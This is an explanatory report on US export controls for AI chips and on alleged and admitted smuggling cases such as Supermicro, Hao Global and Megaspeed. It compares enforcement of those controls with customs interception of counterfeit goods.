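# What the Policing of Counterfeit Goods Shows About Enforcing AI Chip Export Controls

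## What do the AI chip export controls forbid, and who enforces them?

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods can be exported, and to which countries and buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips out of China. It says it worries that large amounts of computing power would help China's armed forces and intelligence services, for instance in cyber-espionage or weapons design. A seller needs a licence to export these chips there, and the government refuses licences for the most powerful ones by default.

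Many chips have reached China despite the controls, through third countries, through shell companies (registered firms with little or no real business) and under false labels. Customs services have dealt with the same methods for decades in policing counterfeits, goods that carry a trademark without the owner's permission, and this work has left a long record of what inspectors catch and miss. Applying that record to chips requires some knowledge of the chips, the rules and the agencies that enforce them.

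### From chip designer to data centre

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed to do the huge number of multiplications that AI models require, many at a time. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for video games. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the best-known ones. Its A100 came out in 2020, followed by the H100 and H200. The B200 belongs to a later, much more powerful generation called Blackwell. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, sells comparable chips.

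Because the chips differ so much in computing power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one H100. The research group Epoch AI uses this unit in its estimate of chip smuggling to China, and its *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 400 A100s as 126 H100e, or a little under a third of an H100 each.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes these chips for Nvidia, with memory that comes mostly from South Korea. Server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus then mount the chips, often eight to a machine, and sell the servers to cloud companies and data centre operators, either directly or through distributors. For example, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed bought from Nvidia and from a server maker called Aivres, ran data centres in Malaysia, and imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between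 2023 and November 2025. Chips on a route like that can get from the factory to the data centre without entering the United States.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, and for advanced AI chips the claim is worldwide. So a Singaporean company that sells a Taiwanese-made H100 to a buyer in Shanghai breaks US law unless it has a US licence, even if no American takes part in the sale.

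### The controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules. Its first rule on AI chips, issued on 7 October 2022, covered every chip above certain performance levels, including the A100 and H100. The law firm ArentFox Schiff explained in *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022) that applications to sell to China would face a "presumption of denial", meaning BIS would refuse them unless the applicant gave it a strong reason to do otherwise.

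Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just under the limits, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts. The A800 was an A100 with the speed of the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its language model, was a similarly cut-down H100. On 17 October 2023 BIS closed that gap by changing what it measured to total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, and performance density is TPP relative to the chip's area. The A800 and H800 exceeded the new limits. Nvidia then announced the H20, which has much less processing power than the H100 but fast memory, so it is better suited to running finished models than to training them. China imported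 nearly $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s by Epoch AI's count.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. Nvidia (2025) reported in a securities filing that the government cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion. The government lifted the ban in July, and in August BIS approved sales of the H20 and of AMD's MI308 on condition that the government receive 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service identified two possible legal obstacles to this arrangement: the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a statute bars BIS from charging fees for licences. By then China had begun to restrict imports of the H20.

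Another dispute is over whether the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms have always needed a licence to buy high-end chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system with countries in three tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Because the rule had restated some of the older requirements, lawyers were unsure whether the subsidiaries still needed a licence. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that they did. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, took this as a belated admission that Chinese firms had been able to buy high-end chips without a licence for more than a year. Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Whether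 there was a gap affects any count of smuggled chips, since a sale that broke no rule was not smuggling.

### The rules as they stand in December 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip far stronger than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS now reviews license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. This covers the H200 but not the B200.

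The conditions require the seller to certify that American customers will suffer no delay. Its total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers so that forbidden parties cannot use the chips remotely. Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips match the application. Chips from Taiwan bound for China therefore have to pass through the United States, where the government collects its 25% as an import tariff.

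The latest change came on 19 November 2026. Until then, Chinese companies could generally rent chips in foreign data centres that they were not allowed to buy. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips that the seller knows will go to a data centre providing a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt. The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and added a licence requirement for five countries with a high risk of diversion. Diversion is the resale of genuine, lawfully bought goods to a buyer or country not allowed to have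 them.

Put together, the two 2026 rules treat sales that could benefit Chinese companies as follows.

| Sale of a controlled AI chip | How BIS treats the application |
|---|---|
| H200 or weaker, from the United States to a buyer in China | Case by case, if the seller meets the conditions |
| Stronger than the H200 (such as the B200), to China | Presumes refusal |
| Any controlled chip, from a third country to China | Presumes refusal |
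| Any controlled chip, to a Chinese-headquartered company elsewhere | Presumes refusal |
| Any controlled chip, to a foreign data centre that rents a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies | Case by case |

BIS has approved far more AI chips for sale to China than have arrived there. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports of the H200 had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August China let in a first batch under its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most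 of each buyer's US-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

Then in November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping these chips, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions some 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval. If the sales figure covered all of them, each chip would have sold for only $4,000, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stock as sold or the count is too high. The main obstacle to H200 sales in China is now Beijing's approval, but Washington's export controls are still the main obstacle for the B200 and its successors, which smugglers have the most reason to carry.

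### Who enforces the rules

BIS grants and refuses licences, investigates suspected violations, and can impose fines or cut a company off from American goods. Sellers also need a licence to send controlled goods to the foreign organisations on its Entity List. US Customs and Border Protection can open and detain cargo leaving the country, using the declarations that exporters file electronically. It has no such power abroad, so when a server travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to China, only foreign customs officers could stop it, and their governments did not write the rule. H200s that go through an American laboratory do pass through US customs, but they already have a licence.

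The Justice Department prosecutes wilful violations as crimes, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, sold its tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015. In July 2025 the company pleaded guilty and paid about $213 million to settle criminal and civil charges together. Prosecutors have since brought several cases over the smuggling of AI chips.

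Sellers are responsible for most of the daily checking, though. A company that exports controlled chips must look into its buyer and act on "red flags", such as an order far too large for the customer's business or a buyer who will not say where the servers will be located. The law punishes a seller who had "knowledge" of a forbidden destination. That includes being aware of a high probability, but a seller who asked few questions can still be hard to punish. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to Kessler that August that chipmakers' checks on their customers were still a weakness in enforcement.

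Sellers sometimes check on equipment they have sold. Epoch AI quotes a press account of a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to confirm that the equipment had been properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips in that order as smuggled.

The official version of such a visit is the end-use check, in which BIS confirms that the declared buyer has the exported good and uses it as declared. BIS makes some checks before deciding on a licence and others after the goods have shipped. An officer, often stationed by BIS at a US embassy, first arranges the visit, which in China goes through the Ministry of Commerce. On site, the officer confirms that the company exists at its address and does the kind of business that would need the goods. After a shipment, the officer also asks to see the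 goods, compares their model and serial numbers with the export papers, and asks whether the buyer has resold any or let others use them.

If the officer cannot confirm these things, BIS can place the company on its Unverified List, which makes sales to it harder. If the host government keeps blocking the visit, BIS can add the company to the Entity List. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed users in China. Even a check that finds no problem shows only where the servers were that day, and the owner can move them the next.

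### Why counterfeits are a useful comparison

Inspectors face much the same problem with chips as with counterfeits, because an unlawful item can look normal. A handbag is counterfeit because of who made it, while the legality of a server shipment depends on who will own the server and where it will end up. Inspectors have to learn these facts from labels, documents or company names, all of which a smuggler can falsify.

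AI chips and counterfeits are also both valuable for their size. Epoch AI values one consignment of 5,600 H100s at $140 million, or $25,000 a chip. At that price, the eight chips in a server weighing about 130 kilograms are worth $200,000. Customs services have spent decades searching for small, valuable goods among millions of ordinary parcels and containers.

Applying results from one trade to the other requires distinguishing three measures. The interception rate is the share of an illegal flow stopped before it arrives. The detection rate is the share ever discovered, including after arrival. Leakage, for chips, is the quantity that reaches a forbidden destination.

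Suppose smugglers send 1,000 controlled chips towards China in one year. Officers seize 100 on the way and 900 arrive. Two years later, investigators obtain a broker's accounts and trace 200 of those 900, which have long since been installed.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interception rate | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Detection rate | (100 + 200) of 1,000 | 30% |
| Leakage | 1,000 − 100 | 900 chips |

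Leakage figures also need a label giving the total they are measured against, because the same 900 smuggled chips can be a small or a large share. If the world's factories made 30,000 such chips that year, 3% of world supply leaked. If China had 2,700 in all, the smuggled ones made up a third of its computing power.

The detection rate is usually higher than the interception rate because, as Epoch AI notes, investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments. Estimates of leakage rely most on the detection rate. An analyst in the example would know of 300 chips and would have to guess what share of the total they were. Epoch AI's middle guess for AI chips is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range is 10% to 80%. At 25%, the 300 known chips would imply a total of 1,200, but the total could be as low as 375 or as high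 as 3,000.

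## How have restricted AI chips reached China?

Most of the smuggled chips that analysts can count appear in criminal cases, nearly all of them American. In these cases, a company outside China, or a front company in the United States, orders servers or chips and declares that it will use them itself or sell them somewhere that needs no licence. Freight companies then carry the goods through a third country, and someone disguises them or changes the papers along the way.

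The strength of the evidence varies by case. A criminal complaint is a federal agent's sworn statement and needs to show only probable cause. An indictment comes from a grand jury but is still an accusation. A guilty plea settles the facts the defendant admits, but only for that defendant. Journalists also tend to confuse the value of what a company bought with the value of what reached China, which differ by about $2 billion in the largest case.

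### Supermicro

That case concerns the Californian server maker Supermicro (formally Super Micro Computer). In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company in 1993 and was a senior vice president and board member. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer".

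According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They had executives of a Southeast Asian company order servers from Supermicro as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the machines in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Because Supermicro had to approve each allocation internally, the group allegedly forged records showing the Southeast Asian company as the final user.

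The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often treat the larger figure as the amount smuggled, as Gerut (2026) does in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*. The real total may be well above $510 million. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds" of diverted servers, but prosecutors also allege that the group set up thousands of dummies to stand in for servers that had already left for China.

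In August 2025 Supermicro's compliance team checked the buyer's stock and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the team was inspecting dummies, non-working copies of the company's machines. According to EconoTimes' account of the indictment, one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer. Digitimes reports an allegation that one of the defendants coordinated with a "friendly" auditor.

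Four months later the Commerce Department came to inspect the same purchases. On 18 December, the day before the visit, cameras filmed Sun and another broker at the warehouse using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them between the dummies and their boxes. Sun then allegedly answered the inspector's questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Anyone who controls the stickers can show officers the serial numbers they expect, so switching on a few of the machines would have been a harder test to pass.

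Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea agreement, which EconoTimes dates to 12 November, requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Sun's plea makes the account of the dummy servers more credible, but no court has yet tested the claims about Liaw. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. The company said its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending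 AI servers to China* (2026).

### Hao Global and the invented brand

Investigators have published much more about a network that ran through Texas, New York and New Jersey. Hao Global, a company near Houston, and its owner Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. The court papers list more than 7,000 chips, according to CyberScoop, which works out at about $23,000 each. Hsu's plea makes the $160 million the best-established of the large totals, though it includes attempted exports.

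Two sworn statements by BIS agents describe how the wider network handled its goods. In separate documents titled *Criminal Complaint*, Fox (2025) set out the case against Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, and O'Neill (2025) set out the case against Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in Brooklyn. The account below is the agents', and the charges are allegations.

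A Houston company whose goods and dates match Hao Global's bought at least $60 million of chips from one American technology company. Chinese companies supplied money for the purchases, some of it through front companies. Buyers in the network claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States, or in places that needed no licence, such as Taiwan and Thailand. Hao Global's chips went to China through Singapore and Malaysia. Trucks also took goods to a logistics firm's warehouses, first in New York and later in New Jersey. The orders sent to the warehouse usually gave the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents.

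At the warehouses, crews of so-called engineers disguised the chips by covering Nvidia's trademarks and barcodes with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand the agents could find no trace of. New labels on the boxes described the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan. Gong allegedly hired the crews and directed them through a chat group whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses".

On 29 April 2025, one crew disguised 60 units. O'Neill infers that these were baseboards, circuit boards that each carry eight GPUs. If so, the crew disguised 480 chips that day, worth about $12 million at the $25,000 per chip that Epoch AI uses for the H100.

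The export papers repeated the false description. From 12 March to at least 13 May 2025, a New York shipping company declared adapters bound for an air freight facility near Toronto's airport. It stated that they needed no licence and left their export classification blank. The papers listed a Colorado company as the exporter, but agents who went to its address found a co-working space where nobody knew of the company. The agents believe that at least one consignment of these "adapters" was Nvidia GPUs for Hong Kong.

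The agents were already investigating on 10 May 2025, when a representative of the warehouse firm told them about 14 pallets in New Jersey and 26 more on the way. Two days later, a Mandarin-speaking undercover agent watched two men changing labels there. One of them told the agent that the relabelling was for "export purposes". The next day, agents took the goods away. They were worth about $30.3 million and included 91 H200 baseboards, which held 728 chips.

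The owners thought the undercover agent had stolen the goods. They offered $1 million for their return, sent six people to inspect the stock and then wired the money to an account that the US government had set up. The inspectors carried photographs of Nvidia baseboards under SANDKYAN labels. After BIS formally detained the goods, members of the group discussed inventing a purchase history for them. In one planning document, they worried that another Colorado company in the chain was a shell that "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS", and suggested building it a simple website.

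A smaller batch of 85 A100s, worth about $663,000, passed through the office of Yuan's company in Virginia. An employee there who was cooperating with the agents photographed the boxes, removed the Nvidia labels as instructed and gave them to the agents. According to the employee, Yuan did not want fake labels in their place because they would look suspicious.

Agents followed the pallet to a New Jersey warehouse that handled only imports, where it now carried labels for "Contactor controllers". The packing slip named a German company, which one of the conspirators had registered through the German consulate in China. After the agents' visit, the papers suddenly listed Taiwan as the destination. BIS detained the pallet and opened all 26 boxes.

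The share of the trade that agents stopped is unknown, because there is no figure for the volume of the whole network, which Fox dates back to November 2023. The $30.3 million from New Jersey is about a fifth of Hsu's $160 million, but that fraction is not an interception rate, because the pallets came from several purchasers. An invoice on one pallet named an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200s, and two bills of lading named a Massachusetts retailer as the seller.

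### Front companies in Florida and California

Despite its name, Janford Realtor, in Tampa, Florida, never completed a property deal, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips for China. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that federal agents arrested four men in November 2025 over shipments that allegedly went from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand.

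Prosecutors say 400 A100s went to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents disrupted two later attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other involving 50 H200s, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) put the group's wire payments from China at $3.89 million.

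The case against Earthmade Computer, in California, is far larger by value and the most recent of the American ones. In October 2026 federal authorities accused its owner, Greg Lui, of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Dennis describes a route from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and on to China, with $176 million in wire payments, though all of this is still alleged.

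The paperwork for the first leg of such a journey can look normal. In a Los Angeles case described by EconoTimes, the shipments left with papers for Malaysia or Singapore, and exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time. An American customs officer who checked the declaration against the rules would have had no reason to stop them. Since November 2026, exports to both countries have needed a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

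Smuggling may have begun as soon as the controls did. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that two people used ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, to send GPUs and other technology to China without licences from October 2022, the month of the first rule, until July 2025. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a federal court in California imposed a sentence of a year and a day in June 2026, apparently in the same case.

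### An attempt that failed

In another case, the sellers' own checks seem to have worked. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English began plotting in May 2023 to get servers from a Californian hardware company, using the names of Thai companies as the supposed buyers. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with chips that needed a licence for export to China. Gerut reports that one company's compliance controls stopped the deal, and that a second order, for 500 servers, also failed.

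The group was careless about what it put in writing. When Kelly allegedly drafted a message seeking partners to move chips to China, Zheng told him to delete every reference to the country, and the exchange is in the court file. Agents arrested Zheng in March 2026, and the other two surrendered days later. Nvidia told CRN that the men had failed its checks and received no GPUs from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*).

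Zheng's group allegedly faked its end-user papers as outsiders to the seller, and its orders failed. In the Supermicro case, the group around Liaw allegedly had a board member and a general manager to steer its orders through, and it kept buying for about two years. Two cases are thin evidence, and only one of them involves a guilty plea, but they suggest that a seller's checks are much weaker against its own senior staff. The failed orders do not prove that Zheng's group got no chips, since a buyer whom one seller rejects can try another.

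### Taiwan's indictment

In Taiwan, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 over 130 servers containing the B300, a later chip in the Blackwell generation. EconoTimes reports the allegation that 74 of the servers, or 57%, entered China. At eight chips to a server, that would be 592 B300s. The other 56 servers either did not enter China or have not been shown to have done so. The indictment distinguishes between servers bought and servers that reached China more clearly than most of the American indictments do.

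### Megaspeed

The largest sum involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that American prosecutors were still investigating in November 2026. It imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit networks through public records. Dividing that sum by Epoch AI's count of at least 136,000 GPUs over almost the same period gives about $34,000 each, so the two figures are consistent.

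The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after seeing signs of possible diversion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). If diversion took place, Megaspeed's data centres should hold fewer chips than it imported. Commerce asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

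Leading House Democrats have since asked whether officials halted the inquiry and whether Nvidia contacted the investigators. The Justice Department has not alleged any wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials. Import records showing that a company bought in 136,000 GPUs do not show whether it diverted any of them. Only a count at the data centres, matched against Nvidia's serial numbers, would show whether the company still has them all.

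C4ADS separately questioned who controls Megaspeed. It found a network of beneficial owners (the people who actually own or control a company) who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent is Chinese, the sales themselves needed licences under BIS's reading of its rules, even if no chip ever left Southeast Asia. Checking who owns Megaspeed requires company records, while checking whether chips left the region requires counting them.

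### Traces in trade and purchasing records

C4ADS also looked for chips that no prosecutor had mentioned. Using trade data, it identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. It also found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without credentials, and most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

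The university records are unusual because they come from buyers in China, so there is no need to infer from a Malaysian invoice where the chips went next. However, a purchase may be recorded before the chips are delivered.

The amounts are much smaller than those in the court cases. The 50 shipments come to less than 3% of what prosecutors say left through the Supermicro scheme in a few weeks. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow, because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. A pallet of baseboards declared as "adapters" would not appear in its data, so the 50 shipments probably represent the less careful part of the trade.

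### How the schemes came to light

The table describes the main schemes as of early December 2026. "Not given" in the last column means officials' published accounts do not identify the first lead.

| Scheme | Value | Route | Concealment | Legal status | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | US, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | False end-user records, unmarked boxes, dummy servers | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large | Not given; a company audit and an official inspection came before the charges |
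| Hao Global and linked network | At least $160 million exported or attempted (admitted); $30.3 million detained in New Jersey | US, then Singapore, Malaysia or Canada, to Hong Kong and China | SANDKYAN labels, "adapter" declarations, shell companies | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Yuan and Gong charged | First lead not given; warehouse firm's tip, undercover visit, employee informant |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s allegedly delivered; two later shipments stopped | US, Malaysia and Thailand, China | Front company, false contracts | Four men arrested, November 2025 | Not given |
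| Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million alleged | Los Angeles, Kuala Lumpur, China | False paperwork alleged | Owner arrested, October 2026 | Not given |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | $170 million order and a second order, both failed | US, Thailand, China (planned) | Thai companies as supposed buyers | Charged, March 2026 | Company checks blocked the orders; lead for the arrests not given |
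| Keelung case | 130 servers; 74 allegedly reached China | Into China; details not given | Not given | Nine people indicted, August 2026 | Not given |
| Megaspeed | $4.6 billion imported; amount diverted, if any, unknown | Southeast Asia; onward route unproven | Opaque ownership | Criminal investigation | Commerce saw signs of diversion in 2024; source not given |

The dollar values in these cases can't be meaningfully added because they measure different things. Dennis's total of roughly $974 million for four of the American cases combines servers allegedly diverted (Supermicro), servers allegedly smuggled (Earthmade), exports completed or attempted (Hao Global) and money received (Janford). EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions, which have produced guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. Hsu's plea is the only one with a large dollar figure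 for the defendant's own exports.

The last column has more gaps than any other. These gaps matter because knowing how investigators found one scheme would help in estimating how many they have missed. Prosecutors have good reasons to withhold this information, since publishing a lead warns other smugglers and can expose a source. The Houston affidavits are the main exception, and they show that tips from people were decisive. The warehouse firm's representative told agents which pallets to look at and when the crew would arrive. The employee in Virginia reported a shipment that agents might otherwise never have seen.

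Documents were less useful for detecting smuggling. The New York shipper filed declarations of "adapters" for two months. Fox describes agents searching them only in May 2025, the month of the warehouse raid, and mentions no earlier query from customs. But once the warehouse firm's representative had named the shipping company, agents found the destination near Toronto and the Colorado exporter's address in those filings. Investigators also traced bank transfers from China in the Houston, Tampa and Earthmade cases, but nobody has said that a bank's report started any of these cases.

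Inspections of the buyer have a mixed record. Supermicro's audit recorded 2,107 servers that prosecutors say were dummies. Commerce inspectors were shown the same dummies in December 2025, and prosecutors filed charges three months later. Prosecutors have not explained whether the inspectors recognized the dummies or already knew about them from another source. At Megaspeed, the on-site check came about a year after Commerce opened its inquiry, so it followed up an existing suspicion. Journalists then brought the company to public attention. C4ADS credits Bloomberg and *The New York Times* with reporting that Megaspeed was the region's largest importer of Nvidia hardware.

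Smuggling on this scale involves many people, which gives investigators more potential witnesses. O'Neill describes a chat group of 20 to 30 members that sent out addresses for labelling jobs. One labeller told agents of suspecting that "it was not a good thing" after seeing online videos about the export ban. Yet the schemes were not discovered quickly. The Supermicro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, 29 months before the charges. Zheng's group allegedly started 34 months before the arrests, and the network behind the SANDKYAN labels had, by Fox's account, been exporting chips for 18 months when the undercover agent entered the warehouse.

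## How much of the trade in counterfeit goods does customs stop?

Nobody can calculate an interception rate from the chip cases, because the total number of chips smuggled is unknown. The exact size of the trade in counterfeit goods is also unknown, but customs services have published seizure figures for decades and have sometimes opened shipments at random, and economists have estimated the size of the whole trade. Dividing seizures by these estimates puts the share that customs stops anywhere from under 1% to about a third.

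### What the seizure figures count

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) made 25,079 seizures of goods that infringed intellectual property rights in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), according to *CBP updates customs enforcement statistics* by the trade law firm ST&R. Most of these goods are counterfeits, though the category also covers pirated copies of works such as films and software. *CBP seizures and penalties climb*, by the freight company Star Concord, gives the value of the seized goods as $7.4 billion.

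A seizure is one enforcement action, which can cover anything from a few items in an envelope to hundreds of boxes in a shipping container. In fiscal 2021, CBP made more than 27,000 seizures containing 102,490 lines of goods, or about four lines each. The number of seizures is therefore a poor measure of the quantity of goods, and most people quote the value instead.

The value of seizures is also misleading, because CBP prices each fake at the manufacturer's suggested retail price for the genuine product. Viviani (2026), in *200 counterfeit Cartier watches worth $28 million seized in Chicago*, reports a seizure at O'Hare airport that works out at $140,000 a watch. If the factory sold the fakes for $200 each, the smuggler lost $40,000. About 70 seizures like that one would account for the entire rise in the value of American seizures between fiscal 2024 and 2025.

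Earlier figures valued seizures at a lower price. According to *Intellectual Property* (2007) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, CBP then used what the importer had paid, plus duties, freight and profit. By the time of GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2018), CBP was using retail prices. The 2023 figure comes from ST&R's *Liquidated damages other customs enforcement efforts saw big jumps in FY 2025*.

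| Fiscal year | US seizures | Value | Price used | Average per seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 14,675 | $155 million | Importer's cost plus profit | $10,600 |
| 2016 | 31,560 | $1.38 billion | Genuine retail price | $43,700 |
| 2021 | Over 27,000 | $3.3 billion | Genuine retail price | About $120,000 |
| 2023 | 19,522 | $2.4 billion | Genuine retail price | $123,000 |
| 2024 | 20,516 | $5.5 billion | Genuine retail price | $268,000 |
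| 2025 | 25,079 | $7.4 billion | Genuine retail price | $295,000 |

Part of the ninefold rise in the value of seizures between 2006 and 2016 comes from the change in how the goods were priced. Between 2016 and 2025 the number of seizures fell by a fifth while their value rose more than fivefold. CBP may have caught bigger consignments or more expensive brands, but it is impossible to tell which from the totals.

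In 2024, EU customs officers detained about 20 million counterfeit articles worth €1.5 billion at the border, according to the European Commission's *European Union detains 112 million counterfeit items worth €3.8 billion in 2024* (2025). The total of 112 million also includes goods that police and market inspectors found inside the EU, which made up more than four-fifths of the items. Only the border figure is relevant to the interception rate, because the goods found inland had already entered the EU or had never crossed a border.

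Both totals rose sharply in 2025. The Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, in *В ЄС за рік вилучили рекордні 196 млн підробок* (2026), reports that customs detained about 42 million items worth almost €2 billion at the border, out of 196 million worth €6.3 billion overall. The number of items stopped at the border more than doubled, but their value rose by about a third, so the average value per item fell from roughly €75 to €48.

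Rising seizures can mean that customs is working better or that more fakes are arriving. CBP cited an 83% rise in the number of seizures between fiscal 2005 and 2006 as a sign of success. GAO found that small seizures from the post and courier services accounted for most of the growth, and concluded that it was impossible to tell which explanation was right. Telling them apart requires an estimate of how many fakes arrive in total, including those that customs misses.

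### How the OECD and EUIPO estimate the whole trade

The best-known estimate of international trade in fakes comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO). They estimated that this trade was worth $467 billion in 2021, or 2.3% of world imports. For the EU alone, they estimated fake imports at about €99 billion.

They start from seizure records but do not simply scale them up. The method has five steps.

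1. They collect seizure records from many customs services and sort them by type of product and by the economy the goods came from.
2. For each product, they divide its share of seizures by its share of imports. If shoes make up 20% of seizures but only 1% of imports, shoes get a factor of 20. If furniture makes up 1% of seizures and 2% of imports, its factor is 0.5.
3. They do the same for each exporting economy. One that supplies 45% of the seized goods but 15% of all imports gets a factor of 3.
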